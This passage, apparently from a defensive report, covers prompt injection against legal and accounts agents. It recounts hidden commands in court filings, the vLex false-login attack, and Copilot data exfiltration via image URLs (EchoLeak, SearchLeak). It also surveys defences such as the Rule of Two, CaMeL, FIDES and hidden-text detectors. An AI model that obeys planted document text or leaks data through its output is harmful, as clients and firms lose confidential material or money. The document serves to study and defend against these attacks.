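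Brazilian law normally leaves the punishment of lawyers to the bar, so that they can represent clients without fear of the court. According to Sagin, the judge held that this protection did not apply because sabotaging the court's systems is not part of representing a client. He spared the worker because a client has neither the technical knowledge nor the access to write the filing.

### A false login window in Vincent AI

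In the two court cases, a court's tool could at worst have produced a biased analysis or draft. In December 2025, PromptArmor showed that a hidden passage could do more harm in Vincent AI, a commercial legal research assistant made by vLex. The legal software firm Clio had bought vLex the month before for $1 billion. More than 200,000 law firms, bar associations and governments use the vLex platform, according to Lee and Wood.

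PromptArmor's *Screen takeover attack in vLex (legal AI acquired for $1B)* describes a user who uploads a study of case law found online. The attacker has added a fake witness quotation containing web page code at the bottom of the document, in white type. The user asks Vincent, vLex's AI assistant, to list the document's direct quotations. Its answer includes the fake one, and the user's browser treats the code as part of the vLex page. The code loads the attacker's website over the chat window, and the site looks like the vLex login screen. In the test, whatever the user typed there appeared in the attacker's server logs.

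The software that displayed the model's answer was at fault because it ran code from an untrusted document. Web developers have long known this kind of fault from sites that display visitors' comments without first making any code in them harmless. PromptArmor calls the attack a prompt injection, although the model did what its user had asked and the false quotation contained no instruction to disobey anyone. As with a false-information attack, separating instructions from data would not have helped, and a guard that looked only for commands could have let the quotation through.

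PromptArmor also found that code in Vincent's answers could run scripts in the user's browser. Because vLex stored the chats, such a script could run again each time someone opened the conversation. An attacker could have used one to steal a session token, the credential that keeps a user logged in, and then read confidential client material on the platform. The researchers showed that a script could reveal session cookies, but they describe theft of client data as a possible result and report no victims. They found no way to run code on vLex's servers or to move data from one customer's account to another's.

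vLex changed the product before PromptArmor published, and PromptArmor praised its speed. The published account does not specify the changes.

### Inspection and reach

Lee and Wood compare the three cases by whether anything inspected the document before the AI read it and by what the AI tool could do with its output.

| Case | Inspection before an AI read the document | What the tool could do with its output | Result |
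|---|---|---|---|
| Elliott, Connecticut | None by software; the judge noticed blank space on paper | The court had no tool reading filings | No effect on the ruling; the judge withdrew electronic filing |
| Parauapebas, Brazil | Galileu flagged the text, by most accounts | Supply reports and draft decisions to a judge | No effect on the ruling; the judge fined two lawyers |
| Vincent AI, test | None that caught the text | Display code that the user's browser would run | False login window; vLex changed the product |

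Checking files for malicious commands affects how likely an attack is to succeed, and the tool's powers limit how much damage it can do. If Galileu had missed the command and followed it, the judge would still have had to approve the draft and could have caught the bias by rereading the file. A Vincent user who typed a password into the fake window would have had no similar chance to stop the attack afterward.

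The attack differed across the three cases, although Lee and Wood describe it as the same. Elliott and the Brazilian lawyers wrote commands, which a model could have refused to follow if it had recognised them as untrusted data. Only a change to how Vincent displayed its answers, or an inspection that found the code first, would have stopped the false quotation.

Connecticut's protection will end when the courts adopt a tool that reads filings. It was also incomplete in July 2026, because the court's decision not to use AI did not protect the defendant's lawyers, who could still put Elliott's motion into their own AI tool.

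### When the other side supplies the documents

PromptArmor advised firms that use vLex to bar staff from uploading documents from unverified sources on the internet. Litigators cannot apply that advice to an opponent's documents, because they have to review them. Spader warned lawyers that an opponent's document production, a witness statement or an expert report could corrupt a tool's output.

In discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents, a firm may receive far more than its lawyers can read. If it uses an AI tool to decide which ones matter, a hidden instruction could make the tool mark a damaging email as irrelevant. This is worse than a slanted summary because no lawyer may open the email. To have a chance of catching the error, the firm would need to check a sample of the documents the tool rejected.

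Due diligence, the inspection of a company before a purchase, has the same weakness. The seller supplies the contracts and gains if the buyer's AI tool misses a damaging clause, such as one that lets a major customer leave when the company changes hands. In contract review, the other party could return a draft with a new liability clause in plain sight and a hidden instruction telling the tool to leave that clause out of its list of changes. A client who relies on the list might then sign without knowing about the clause.

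These risks are inferred from how the tools work. The court cases described here all concern filings, where a judge can examine the document and punish whoever signed it. No judge supervises the exchange when a buyer's tool misreads a seller's documents. Bush and Gray (2026) also point out in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* that non-lawyers are not bound by lawyers' professional rules. Non-lawyers might still face a claim for fraud or unfair competition.

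Bush and Gray find that the incentives for prompt injection are strongest in patent applications. Since January 2024, US applicants have had to submit the main parts of an application as a Word file or pay a surcharge, and examiners search the text with an AI tool. A competitor can also submit documents describing earlier inventions, which go into the applicant's file for the examiner to consider. A competitor who wants the patent to be narrow therefore has both a motive to hide text in those documents and a legitimate way to deliver them. Beyond any fine, an applicant who hid text would risk the patent becoming unenforceable, which could happen if a court found deliberate deception.

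A firm that finds hidden text in the other side's documents should be slow to accuse anyone. Sagin notes that some law offices keep reminders to their staff in white type in their templates, and these can end up in the finished PDF. Scanned documents often contain an invisible text layer that makes them searchable. In discovery, the opponent may also be passing on a document that a third party wrote years earlier. The wording usually helps show what the text was for, since a note addressed to an AI system is hard to explain as a reminder to a colleague, but it does not identify who added the text.

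### How many cases courts have found

Known attempts are no longer rare in Brazil. In June 2026, cases had been reported in São Paulo, Pará and Paraíba, and these may be only a small share of the total (Tavares, *A tentativa 'invisível' de manipular a Justiça com IA que preocupa tribunais*, 2026). The same month, a judge in Sousa, Paraíba, fined a lawyer R$32,800 for inserting hidden commands (PB Agora, *Advogado é multado em quase R$ 33 mil por inserir comandos ocultos*, 2026). The bar in Rondônia provisionally suspended another lawyer (Rondônia Dinâmica, 2026). In July, the Paraíba bar suspended two more during an investigation (PB Agora, *Advogados da PB são suspensos por suspeita de tentarem manipular IA*, 2026).

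Brazil's Supreme Court detected its first case of prompt injection in September. Macia (2026), in *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado em primeiro caso*, describes two identical hidden passages of more than 400 words, in which a lawyer argued for his client's appeal and suggested the result. He admitted it, said his client had not known, and blamed his distress that lower courts had not considered his point. Two justices voted to fine him twice the monthly minimum wage (R$3,242). One of them, Cristiano Zanin, said he did not use AI to analyse cases, so here too there may have been no AI for the text to influence. The court's screening tool found the text, according to Agência Brasil's *Zanin manda investigar uso de IA para burlar sistema do STF* (2026). It was somewhat harder to detect than the line in Parauapebas because much of it was legal argument.

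On 30 September Justice Alexandre de Moraes fined a different lawyer R$5,000 over a hidden command to refuse all instructions from GPT. The lawyer denied inserting it and said he had only filed a document that another lawyer had prepared (Pontes, 2026, *Moraes multa em R$ 5 mil advogado que tentou burlar sistema*). He later appealed. His defence shows a limit of the evidence from courts, because the person who signs a filing is responsible for it but may not have planted the text.

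The figure of 83 cases comes from a 1 November broadcast of the television programme *Fantástico*. According to RedeTV!'s *Advogado é multado por comando escondido para driblar IA no STF* (2026), it covers state courts, the Supreme Court and the Superior Court of Justice, the highest court for most non-constitutional matters. *STJ encontra comandos ocultos em pelo menos 40 peças processuais* (Bonin, 2026) reports that by 11 November the Superior Court of Justice had found hidden commands in at least 40 filings. Some of these filings probably belong to the 83 cases, and one case can involve several filings, so the two numbers should not be added.

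In September, Bush and Gray still described Elliott's sanction as apparently the first for an attack aimed at a US court. Brazilian courts use AI widely, which gives lawyers a reason to try such attacks, and some courts there now search for hidden text, which makes detection more likely. The contrast between the two countries therefore does not show that Brazilian lawyers are less honest.

Brazilian authorities have also started to write rules about input to AI tools. The National Council of Justice approved guidance on hidden commands in petitions in June (Macia, *CNJ aprova orientações para combater comandos ocultos à IA em petições*, 2026). A research centre of the Minas Gerais courts classifies the practice as a form of bad-faith litigation (CIJMG, *O fenômeno do prompt oculto como nova modalidade de litigância de má-fé*, 2026). Acre's courts endorsed that position in July and adopted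 a security protocol against prompt injection in legal work (CIJAC, *Adesão à Nota Técnica CIJMG Nº 19/2026*, 2026).

The deterrent effect of these measures depends on how often courts find the hidden text. Sagin argues that hiding a command isn't worth the risk for a lawyer, because the gain is small and uncertain while the penalty is certain. But the penalty is certain only if the command is discovered, and nobody has published the share of hidden commands that courts miss. In May Sagin wrote that, judging by public documents, most Brazilian court systems relied on human review and had no automatic filter. In November Justice Luis Felipe Salomão told Bonin that all the systems used in the court's daily work had barriers against this kind of fraud.

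Sagin expects later audits to find old attacks easily, because a national database called Codex held about 3.6 billion court documents as plain text in 2023. A search could pick out sentences addressed to an AI system. But plain text doesn't preserve colour or type size, so a hidden passage that reads like ordinary argument would look like the rest of the filing until someone compared it with the original page.

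## Deciding what an agent may read and do

Banks and law firms have to read text from outsiders, so whoever runs an agent should assume that malicious text will reach it and decide in advance what the agent will be able to do after reading it. Limits on access and actions are the most dependable defence against prompt injection, because ordinary software can enforce them even when an attack has fooled the model. However, in some tests the strictest designs roughly halved the number of banking tasks that an agent completed.

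### The inventory

A defender starts by listing every source the agent reads, who can write to each one, every action the agent can take and every way data can leave. The table lists these for an imagined accounts-payable agent, which processes a company's incoming invoices.

| Connection | Who can write to it | What the agent can do there | How data could leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice inbox | Anyone who knows the address | Read and reply | Replies and attachments |
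| Supplier register | Accounts staff | Read and change bank details | No direct path |
| Contracts folder | Staff, and suppliers who drafted the contracts | Read | No direct path |
| Bank account | Staff, and anyone who sends the company money | Read transactions and make payments | The reference field of a payment |
| Web search | Anyone with a website | Search and open pages | The address of each page it requests |
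| Chat window | The employee | Answer questions | Links and images in the answers |

The second column is easy to get wrong. If staff copy names and notes from invoices into the supplier register, suppliers have written part of it, even though it looks like an internal record. Outsiders also write part of a bank's transaction list, as the Bunq test showed.

The ways data can leave an agent are harder to spot. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, points out that any tool able to make a web request can send data out, even if it only loads an image, as in the Ramp test, or shows a link for the user to click. An agent with no email tool may still leak data through its chat window.

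OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for heads of security, recommends reviewing tools both individually and in combination, because an agent that can read sensitive records can leak them if it can also send messages. The guide also recommends a fresh review when a tool changes, since an update may give a read-only connection write access. For each agent, the defender should work out the "maximum completed effect", the most serious thing it can complete before an independent person or system makes another decision.

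The guide gives an example with no attacker, in which an invoice agent notices that the company's document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it to keep processing invoices. The vendor and amount may both be within the payment rules, but nobody has authorised the agent to enter into a contract. An inventory that lists this action only as "make payments" would not show this problem, so it should also record what the payments are for.

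### The lethal trifecta and EchoLeak

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a quick test to apply to the finished inventory. The three elements are access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could be used to steal data. An attacker can trick an agent that has all three into collecting private data and sending it out. Removing any one of them prevents this attack.

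EchoLeak was a flaw that the company Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Outlook, Word, Teams and other Microsoft office programs. It combined three things: Copilot could read an employee's files and messages, those messages included email from strangers, and Copilot's answers could contain images that the employee's app would fetch from the web.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an attack that began with an ordinary-looking email to an employee. When the employee later asked Copilot about something confidential, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal material. Following the email's instructions, it put confidential details into the address of an image in its answer. The app fetched the image automatically, which sent the details to the attacker's server. Researchers call this a zero-click attack because the employee had to use Copilot but did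 not have to click on anything.

Microsoft had three safeguards against this attack, and all of them failed. A classifier for injected instructions missed these, which were worded as a request to the human recipient. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers but did not recognise the kind of link the attacker used. The app could load images only from approved addresses, but one of those belonged to a Microsoft service that would fetch an outside page on request.

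Aim reported the flaw in January 2025. Goldman (2025) reports in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* that Microsoft attempted a fix in April and found related problems in May, so the repair took five months. Microsoft said the flaw had not affected any customers. *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in the database of the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE, rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10.

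EchoLeak was a prompt injection attack demonstrated by researchers. Its zero-click delivery was relatively new, but Willison lists more than a dozen earlier demonstrations against named products, beginning with ChatGPT in April 2023. Reddy and Gujral therefore overstate the case when they call EchoLeak the first known instance of prompt injection causing concrete data theft from an AI system in commercial use.

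Willison notes that vendors usually fixed such flaws by blocking the route by which data left, but Copilot's later history shows the weakness of that approach. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* describes SearchLeak, which the security company Varonis disclosed in June 2026. When a victim clicked a link to a genuine Microsoft address, Copilot searched their mailbox and again put what it found into an image address. The request for the image again went through an approved service, this time Bing. Microsoft's software neutralised code in Copilot's answers only once an answer was complete, by which time the browser had already fetched the image. Microsoft patched another Copilot flaw in August, according to the machine-written summary in OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026). Each repair blocked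 one route, but Copilot still had access to private data, untrusted text and the web.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the trifecta into a design rule and widens it. Until researchers find a way to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within one session:

- [A] It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It can have access to sensitive systems or private data.
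- [C] It can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three and the agent cannot start a new session with an empty context, the agent should not act without human approval or another reliable check.

Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, such as a record or a bank balance. The main difference between Meta's properties and the trifecta is that Meta's include changing state, whereas the trifecta concerns only data theft. Suppose an agent reads invoices and edits the supplier register but cannot contact anyone outside the company. It lacks the third part of the trifecta but has all three of Meta's properties, and an attacker could use it to redirect payments.

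The accounts department has three ways to comply. It can let the agent act freely but show it only documents from trusted authors, which won't work for supplier invoices. It can let the agent read anything and act, but keep it away from company records and accounts. Or it can let the agent read both invoices and records, and have an employee approve anything before the agent sends or changes it. The last option suits most financial and legal work. Meta also allows an agent to switch between these options within a session. For example, the agent can search the web first, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files.

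The rule covers some attacks only if its terms are read broadly. The agent that paid $3 for a worthless software licence in Zscaler's test needed no private data, so it breaks the rule only if its payment account counts as a sensitive system. The Bunq assistant would arguably pass, because it read untrusted text and private records but could only answer the customer. Meta says the rule does not protect against misinformation in an agent's answers, which it classes as a lower-consequence outcome. But a bank customer who believes an assistant's false request to confirm their identity could lose all the money in their account.

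### Limits that ordinary software can enforce

A system prompt that forbids payments to strangers does not block them, because the model can follow an attacker's text instead. OpenAI recommends placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits. For example, the payment system should reject any payment above the cap, even if the agent has approved it.

An agent should have access only to the records of the client or matter it is working on. In SearchLeak, Copilot could reach anything the signed-in user could, so one successful attack exposed the whole mailbox and every indexed file. A law firm can instead issue the agent a temporary credential for one matter and start a new session for the next. A hostile document from an opponent could then expose that matter but no other client's files. The credential and the file system have to enforce this separation, because a hostile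 document can override an instruction to stay within one matter. Some jobs, such as checking a new client for conflicts of interest, require a search across matters, and a firm can give those to a separate tool that returns only names.

An agent should have read-only access by default and be allowed to write, send or delete only when there is a reason for it. LLRX advises law firms to prohibit agents from sending or deleting anything on their own. Read-only access does not prevent leaks, however, if the agent can open web pages. *SoK* offers a scale of autonomy for financial agents. At level 0 the agent only gives advice, and at level 1 it carries out pre-approved types of transaction within strict limits while people approve the exceptions. At level 2 it makes a broad range of transactions under a policy that people review periodically, and at level 3 it runs a portfolio with no human oversight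 of individual transactions. A firm can begin at level 0 and raise the level for one type of transaction at a time.

For payments, the agent should choose a supplier from a fixed list and never supply an account number itself. The payment system looks up the number. The same approach works for email recipients and web addresses. Meta suggests letting an agent visit only addresses that a trusted source has returned, and none that the agent has constructed. EchoLeak and SearchLeak show that approving a whole domain is too broad, because an attacker may find a service there that forwards requests. The list also gives no protection if the agent can edit it.

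The program that displays an agent's answers should treat them as plain text, without loading images or running code, and should show links only to addresses on the firm's list. These restrictions would have blocked the route by which data left in EchoLeak and prevented the false login window in Vincent AI. The program must apply them before it displays the first word, as SearchLeak showed. In a spreadsheet, the equivalent is to block formulas that contact outside servers. Users lose some convenience, such as clickable citations to outside websites.

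Human approval is the last of these controls, and its value depends on what the approver sees. An agent that has been misled may describe its request inaccurately. OpenAI therefore recommends showing the proposed effect, the record or account it would change, and the destination. The software should take those details from the payment request and the supplier register, and either omit the agent's explanation or label it as the agent's. If the agent asks to pay £4,200 to the stationery supplier, the approver should see the number of the receiving account, and a warning if it differs from the one on file.

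### Keeping untrusted text from choosing the actions

These controls limit what a misled agent can do. Researchers have also designed agents in which untrusted text cannot influence which actions the agent takes. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) states the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a consequential action. The paper argues that general-purpose agents built on current models are unlikely to give reliable guarantees, so it recommends agents with deliberately restricted abilities.

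In the simplest such design, the model writes a plan before any records are read. When an employee types "pay the invoices due this week", the model sees only that request and writes out the steps, which the software then carries out. A sentence in an invoice cannot add a step because the plan is complete before the software opens the first invoice.

The plan still needs facts from the invoices, such as the amounts. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes a solution, proposed by Willison in 2023, that splits the work between two models. A privileged model makes the plan and never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. It might extract the amount from an invoice, and the plan would refer to the result by name, as a program refers to a variable. An attacker can still fool the quarantined model, but the worst that model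 can do is return a false value.

If the plan pays whatever account number the quarantined model finds, an attacker can redirect the payment by changing only that number. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, addresses this by tracking where data came from. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, explains how it works. The privileged model writes its plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. As the program runs, CaMeL tags every value with its sources and with who may read it. Before each tool call, CaMeL passes the arguments and their tags to a policy, a small function that returns "allow" or "deny". A company's policy could deny any payment whose account number came from an invoice and allow one whose number came from the supplier register.

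*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes FIDES, a related system that Costa, Köpf and colleagues built at Microsoft. Its planning model works one step at a time instead of fixing the whole plan in advance. When a tool returns untrusted text, the software stores the text in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The planning model can query a quarantined model about the contents. If the planning model opens the variable itself, the software treats everything it does afterwards as influenced by an outsider and blocks consequential actions.

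The labels follow two rules when the agent combines documents. Let *R(x)* be the set of people who may read document *x*, and *W(x)* the set of people who could have written to it. Only people in *R(x)* ∩ *R(y)* may read text derived from documents *x* and *y*, and its possible writers are *W(x)* ∪ *W(y)*. For example, if Ana, Ben and Carla may read a contract, and Ben, Carla and David may read a memo, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. FIDES lets the agent send the summary to a group only if every member may read it.

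Some decisions have to depend on what a document contains. For these, Costa and colleagues would let the quarantined model give the planning model a yes or no, or a choice from a short list. The planning model could then learn that an email contains a meeting request without seeing the email's wording, and a one-word answer has no room for an injected instruction.

### The cost in completed tasks

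Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks paired with prompt injections. The tasks involve an office suite, a bank, a travel service and the messaging program Slack. Against an agent using GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded without protection and none succeeded with FIDES and its policies.

| Type of task | Completed without protection | Completed with FIDES and policies |
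|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 47.6% |

The paper's summary reports that FIDES completes 8 percent more tasks than a basic agent, but that agent is also subject to policy checks. A company that added FIDES to an unprotected agent would see it complete fewer tasks, as the table shows. Most of the failures were by design, because many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. A better model helped with the rest, and with OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68 percent of the travel tasks. The test did not use the yes-or-no answers described above, which might have allowed FIDES to complete some of the others.

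The test was easier than real use in one respect, because the researchers marked a data field as untrusted only if one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A real company does not know which fields an attacker will choose, so it would have to distrust more of them and would probably block more work.

Published results differ widely on how much CaMeL reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) credits it with stopping nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks at "comparable task performance", but later tests found a substantial loss. In *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, while the rival completed 59. *AutoDojo* found CaMeL the most effective defence overall, but also the one that reduced task performance most on four of the five models tested. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026),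 in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of banking tasks it completed.

CaMeL seems to reduce task completion less as models improve. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran groups of cooperating agents on 112 industrial maintenance tasks. CaMeL reduced the share they completed by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. These runs used no security policies, so the figures measure only the effect of planning ahead. A company that also enforced rules about payees would probably see a larger drop.

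Most of the failures happened because the plan could not adapt to what the agents found. In some, an agent that could not find data for the requested period returned data for a nearby one, and the program carried on. In an accounts department, the same fault could put May's figures into June's report with no attacker involved. Setting up the system also takes work, because CaMeL's planner needs a description of each tool's output format in advance, and someone has to write those descriptions.

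### Attacks that still get through

Peters-Gill and colleagues found that an attack can succeed across several CaMeL agents even when each agent follows its own rules. They gave one agent a database of job applicants, another the power to send messages, and a third the job of coordinating them. An instruction planted in the database reached the coordinator as untrusted data, and the coordinator pasted it into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as a trusted instruction from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. An accounts department could create the same vulnerability by having one agent read invoices and write payment requests for another.

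The researchers' fix gives agents separate channels for instructions and data. In their adaptation of AgentDojo, attackers succeeded in 12.9 percent of cases without protection, 0.2 percent with CaMeL on each agent and none with the separate channels. Results varied widely between models. Without protection, GPT-4.1 followed 36.1 percent of the injections and GPT-5.5 followed none, so this benchmark is of little use for measuring what CaMeL adds to the newest models.

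*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested a harder kind of attack, which plants misleading data instead of instructions. These attacks succeeded in 49.1 percent of cases against an unprotected agent and in 23.1 percent against CaMeL with normal policies. CaMeL's strict setting, which also tracks how data indirectly influences a program's decisions, stopped all of them. But according to the paper, complete policies are much harder to write for real systems than for a benchmark.

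*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) generated new attack cases because a recent model had resisted all the older ones selected for the test. CaMeL cut the attack success rate from 17.5 to 2.5 percent and completed 27.5 percent of the tasks. One filter allowed 7.5 percent of the attacks but completed 90 percent of the tasks. All the reported rates are multiples of 2.5, which suggests a set of about 40 cases, so the two defenses may differ by only two successful attacks. Even so, the comparison shows a tradeoff between security and completed tasks. A filter may be good enough for an agent that drafts replies for an employee to read, while CaMeL's stronger protection may be worth the lost tasks for an agent that can send money.

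Garby and colleagues also found errors in CaMeL's tracking. Suppose a program sets a marker to "rich" and changes it to "not rich" only if a customer's balance is low. When the balance is high, the program does not change the marker, so CaMeL does not record that the marker depends on the balance. It therefore tags the marker as public, even though the marker reveals that the balance is high. An attacker cannot normally write the program, so this leak would probably occur only if the program happened to contain such a step. Garby and colleagues built an alternative and gave a computer-checked proof that its tracking is correct. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did when run without policy checks.

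### An invoice that asks for new bank details

Suppose a fraudster has written a sentence into the stationery supplier's £4,200 invoice, telling the accounts-payable agent that the supplier has changed banks and that the agent must update the register before paying. An employee asks the agent to pay the invoices due this week. With no protection, the agent may save the new account number and send the money there. Next month's payment would go there too.

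| Measure | What it stops | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Separate access for each company | Changes to the registers of other companies the agent serves | The agent changes this company's register |
| Read-only register | The agent saving the new number | The agent pays the number printed on the invoice, or an employee makes the change |
| Fixed list of payees | Payment to an account outside the register | An employee adds the false account |
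| Plain-text output | A clickable link to a fake confirmation page | The false number appears in the answer as text |
| Approval with details from the register | The change, if the employee notices the difference and checks it | The employee approves from habit, or calls the number on the invoice |
| Planning before reading | An extra step that edits the register | The plan takes the account number from the invoice |
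| Tracking of data origin | A payment or change that uses a number from the invoice | Nobody wrote the necessary rule, or the rule has a gap |

The result depends on the employee's request. If they had asked the agent to update the supplier records from this month's invoices, changing bank details would have been a legitimate step in the plan. Planning before reading would not have stopped the attack, and the company would have had to rely on its rules about data origin or on the approver.

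The supplier may really have changed banks, but the invoice can't prove it, because a fraudster can copy everything a real notice would contain. Someone has to call the supplier on a number that was on file before the invoice arrived.

For this job, a company can get most of the protection without CaMeL or FIDES. It can make the register read-only for the agent, have the payment system look up account numbers, and require an employee to confirm each change of bank details by telephone. Suppliers seldom change banks, so the calls would take little time. CaMeL and FIDES are more useful when an agent must combine many tools in ways that nobody can list in advance.

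### Approvals, dependent tasks and slanted summaries

People stop reading approval requests when they see too many. Costa and colleagues call this confirmation fatigue, and Meta warns of users who blindly confirm a warning, but neither measured how often it happens. If an employee reviews 300 payments a week and one a year is fraudulent, they will see more than 15,000 harmless requests for each fraudulent one. Asking only about exceptions, such as a new payee or a changed account number, makes each request more likely to deserve attention. A threshold based only on the amount would miss payments as small as the $3 licence fee and would not cover changes of bank details, which have no amount.

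Some tasks, such as adjusting the rent according to a landlord's notice, depend on an outsider's text. Costa and colleagues count 43.8 percent of AgentDojo's banking tasks as this kind. The company can limit the text's influence, for instance by accepting a new rent only if it is within 10 percent of the old one and sending anything else to an employee. The landlord, or someone posing as the landlord, could still raise the rent by up to 10 percent.

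Limiting the quarantined model to a yes-or-no answer prevents it from passing on an instruction, but an attacker may only need to change the answer. If a yes to "do these goods match the order?" releases a payment, a supplier who can turn a no into a yes gets paid. Peters-Gill and colleagues call the general problem branch steering, in which untrusted text cannot add a path to the plan but can determine which existing path the agent follows. Any yes that releases money therefore needs evidence from another source, such as the warehouse's own delivery record.

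Controls on actions also do not correct a slanted summary. Costa and colleagues give the example of an agent that summarises three emails and sends the result to a colleague. An instruction in one email could make the quarantined model produce an empty summary, which the agent would then send to the right person without breaking any rule. When the researchers reviewed the attacks on FIDES by hand, they did not count an attack as successful if it altered text without changing the agent's actions or leaking data. That is reasonable in a test of control over actions, but altered text may itself harm a lawyer who relies on it.

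FIDES could block such a message with a stricter policy that allows only trusted content. But that policy would also prevent the agent from ever sending a summary of an opponent's filing, because the summary is made entirely from the opponent's text. Even an agent that has no tools, works on a single matter and shows only plain text could leave the paragraph that decides the case out of its summary.

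## Screening incoming documents for instructions aimed at the AI

A hostile document can slant an agent's summary even when the agent's actions are limited, so a firm should also inspect documents before the agent reads them. Software can find most hidden text by comparing what a page shows with what its file contains. Instructions in ordinary visible type are harder to find. In the first published test on legal contracts, large language models did well, but the small classifiers that many developers use as guards did badly. Employees of a contract-review company ran that test and planted the attacks themselves.

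### Why a person and a program can see different text

A PDF file stores characters along with instructions for drawing them, including their font, size, colour and position. A viewer follows those instructions to display the page, but a program that prepares the file for a language model usually copies out the characters without drawing anything. The copy therefore includes text hidden from a person reading the page, such as white type on a white page, type too small to see, text beyond the edge of the page and text underneath an image.

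This problem predates the AI systems it now affects. Markwood, Shen and colleagues (2017), in *PDF Mirage*, made PDFs that looked one way to people and another way to software. They used these to manipulate the systems that assign conference papers to reviewers, get past the plagiarism checker Turnitin and make search engines list pages under unrelated words. In Schlegel's thought experiment, *Are We Reading the Same Brief?*, an invisible sentence makes a court's case management system approve a defective filing.

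Converting a file to plain text removes the evidence that instructions were hidden in it. In *CrackedPDFs*, Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) gave Meta's Prompt Guard only the extracted text of PDFs with hidden instructions, and it detected 25 percent of them. Their own detector, which also examined how each file draws its text, missed 2 of 973 hostile files and wrongly flagged 78 of 1,946 harmless ones, or 4 percent.

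All of those files were synthetic one-page PDFs, so the detector might do worse on real ones. A separate test used messages hidden in acrostics, a method absent from the detector's training. The detector scored the hostile file above its harmless counterpart in only 42 percent of pairs, which is worse than guessing.

### Reading the page as an image

Optical character recognition (OCR) turns a picture of a page into text. If a firm's software converts every page to an image and gives the model only the OCR text, the model should receive roughly what a person would see. Thomson Reuters' *When a filing says one thing to the judge* states that the company's legal assistant, CoCounsel, handles Word and PDF files this way and that hidden instructions therefore never reach the AI. This is the vendor's own account and includes no test results.

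The law firm Kilpatrick warns that white or tiny text may remain readable to OCR. Whether OCR can read it depends on how faint the text is. Murray (2025) found in *PhantomLint* that a common OCR program could read nearly white type on a white page that a person would have missed. Murray's remedy was to blur the low-contrast parts of the image before running OCR. A firm that relies on OCR should ask its vendor how the product handles such text.

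OCR can also misread a digit in an invoice or miss genuine small print, which may contain a contract's most important terms. If the firm discards the original text, it will never learn that someone tried to deceive its agent.

### Comparing the image with the file

Murray's tool, PhantomLint, compares the text extracted from a document with the text visible on the page. It first searches the extracted text for passages that resemble instructions to an AI, using a list of ten typical phrases. For each match, it renders the smallest area of the page that contains the passage as an image and runs OCR on it. It treats any extracted words missing from the OCR result as hidden. The tool needs no separate rules for white type, tiny type or other ways of hiding text because it checks only whether the words are visible.

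PhantomLint found the hidden instructions in all 26 documents that Murray built to test different hiding methods. It also found hidden instructions in all 113 real documents that contained them, mostly CVs and academic papers. Among 3,257 papers accepted by a machine learning conference, it raised three false alarms (about 0.09 percent), all from OCR errors. Scanning a paper took 68 seconds on average on a 2021 laptop.

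PhantomLint's perfect score on real documents is little evidence that it can catch unusual wording, because Murray found most of those documents by searching the web for known attack phrases, and PhantomLint searches for similar phrases. The conference's organisers had reported hidden instructions in accepted papers, but PhantomLint found none, so either the authors had removed them or the tool missed them. The phrase list was also written for peer review and hiring, so a firm would need its own list for contracts and invoices.

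PhantomLint would miss hidden text that contains no instructions, because it checks only passages that look like instructions. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, examined 196,682 real résumés and detected deliberately hidden text in 2,030, about 1 percent. More than 90 percent of those résumés contained no hidden instructions, only material such as extra skills that might raise the applicant's score. A supplier could hide false qualifications in a bid in the same way.

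Zhang and colleagues built two detectors that look for any hidden text:

| | Rules first, then a language model | Page image compared with extracted text |
|---|---|---|
| How it works | Rules on size, colour and visible ink pick out suspicious text, and a model judges whether it is deliberate | A model receives the page images and the text and reports what is missing from the images |
| Time per résumé | 1.35 seconds | 24.82 seconds |
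| Cost per résumé | $0.0001 | $0.0134 |
| Share of alarms that were correct (estimate) | 86.1% | 92.7% |

When both detectors flagged a résumé, all 100 cases the researchers checked by hand were deliberate. The share was 60 percent when only the rules-first detector flagged it and 48 percent when only the image comparison did. The innocent causes included watermark fragments, decorative lettering and odd headers. The image-comparison model also sometimes misclassified visible text as hidden, and it timed out on some files longer than 20 pages. For long contracts, a firm could run the rules, which take little computation, on everything and compare images page by page only where the rules find something.

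### Instructions in plain sight

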